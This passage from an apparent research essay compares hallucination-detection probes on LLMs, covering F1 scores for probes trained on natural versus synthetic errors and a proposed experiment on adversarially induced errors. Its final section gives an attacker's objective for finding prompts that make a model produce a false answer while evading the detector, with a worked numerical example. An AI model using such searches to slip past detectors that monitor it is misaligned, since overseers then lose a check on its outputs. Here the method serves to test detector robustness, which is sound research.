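The table gives the F1 scores of probes on natural hallucinations. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the probe flagged. The last column gives the score of a random guesser that flags responses at the rate that maximizes its F1.

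| Task | Trained on natural errors | Trained on synthetic errors | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Detectors trained on synthetic examples did no better than guessing on the restaurant descriptions and only slightly better on conversation. Detectors trained the same way scored 0.86 to 0.99 on synthetic test examples, so a developer who tested only on those would have expected an excellent detector. The news comparison is a little unfair because its synthetic training set was smaller.

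In two of the three tasks, probes trained on natural errors also detected synthetic ones, although training on synthetic errors was not enough to detect natural ones well. The probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 on synthetic errors in conversation and 0.94 in restaurant descriptions. Flagging everything would score 0.67, since half of the synthetic examples were hallucinations. On news summaries, these probes scored only 0.17. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their annotation rules differed from those used for the edited summaries.

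A likely reason is that people invent different errors from the ones models make. The probe also has to process text that the model didn't write, but this can't be the whole explanation, because probes on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 did about as well on the 13-billion version's natural errors.

Hallucinations from an attack differ because the model writes them itself. They could still have different internal causes from an ordinary hallucination such as an invented birthday, even if the sentences look alike, and then a detector or remedy that works on one kind may fail on the other. Simhi and colleagues also induced their confident errors, though with a fixed introduction rather than a search, so confidence may be less misleading on ordinary prompts.

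### Testing detectors on attacks

The most direct way to compare natural and induced errors is to train a detector on each kind and test it on the other. An experimenter could collect one open model's false answers to ordinary questions as the natural set. For the induced set, the experimenter could take questions that the model normally gets right and reword them, using the meaning-preserving searches of Sharma and colleagues, until it gets them wrong.

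Both sets need correct answers for comparison. For the induced set, these should come from reworded questions that the model still answers correctly, which the searches produce in large numbers. Otherwise the detector could succeed by recognising unusual prompts, which is a problem with the entropy defence in *LLM Lies*. The experimenter should also match the answers for length and grade them by hand or with a judge model whose verdicts people have checked.

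If a detector trained on natural hallucinations transferred well to induced ones, and vice versa, that would suggest the two share a signal and would support using attacks to study ordinary errors. If only the detector trained on natural errors transferred, as in two of CH-Wang and colleagues' tasks, induced errors would probably be a narrower kind. If neither transferred, that would suggest attacks cause a different kind of error, at least as far as these detectors can measure. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) raises a related question about errors in using software tools.

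An attacker could also target the detector. If s(x, ỹ) is the detector's score for the false answer ỹ to prompt x, the search would look for the prompt that maximises

log P(ỹ | x) − λ s(x, ỹ)

where λ sets how much weight avoiding detection gets. With λ = 1, a prompt with a log-probability of −2 and a detector score of 0.9 gets −2.9. Another with a log-probability of −2.5 and a score of 0.2 gets −2.7, so the search prefers the second, even though it makes the false answer less likely.

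If the search lowered the score to the level of correct answers while the model still gave the false answer, the signal would not be necessary for hallucination. If thorough searches failed because every prompt that produced the false answer also raised the score, this would be much stronger evidence of a separate hallucination signal than a high AUROC on a fixed dataset.
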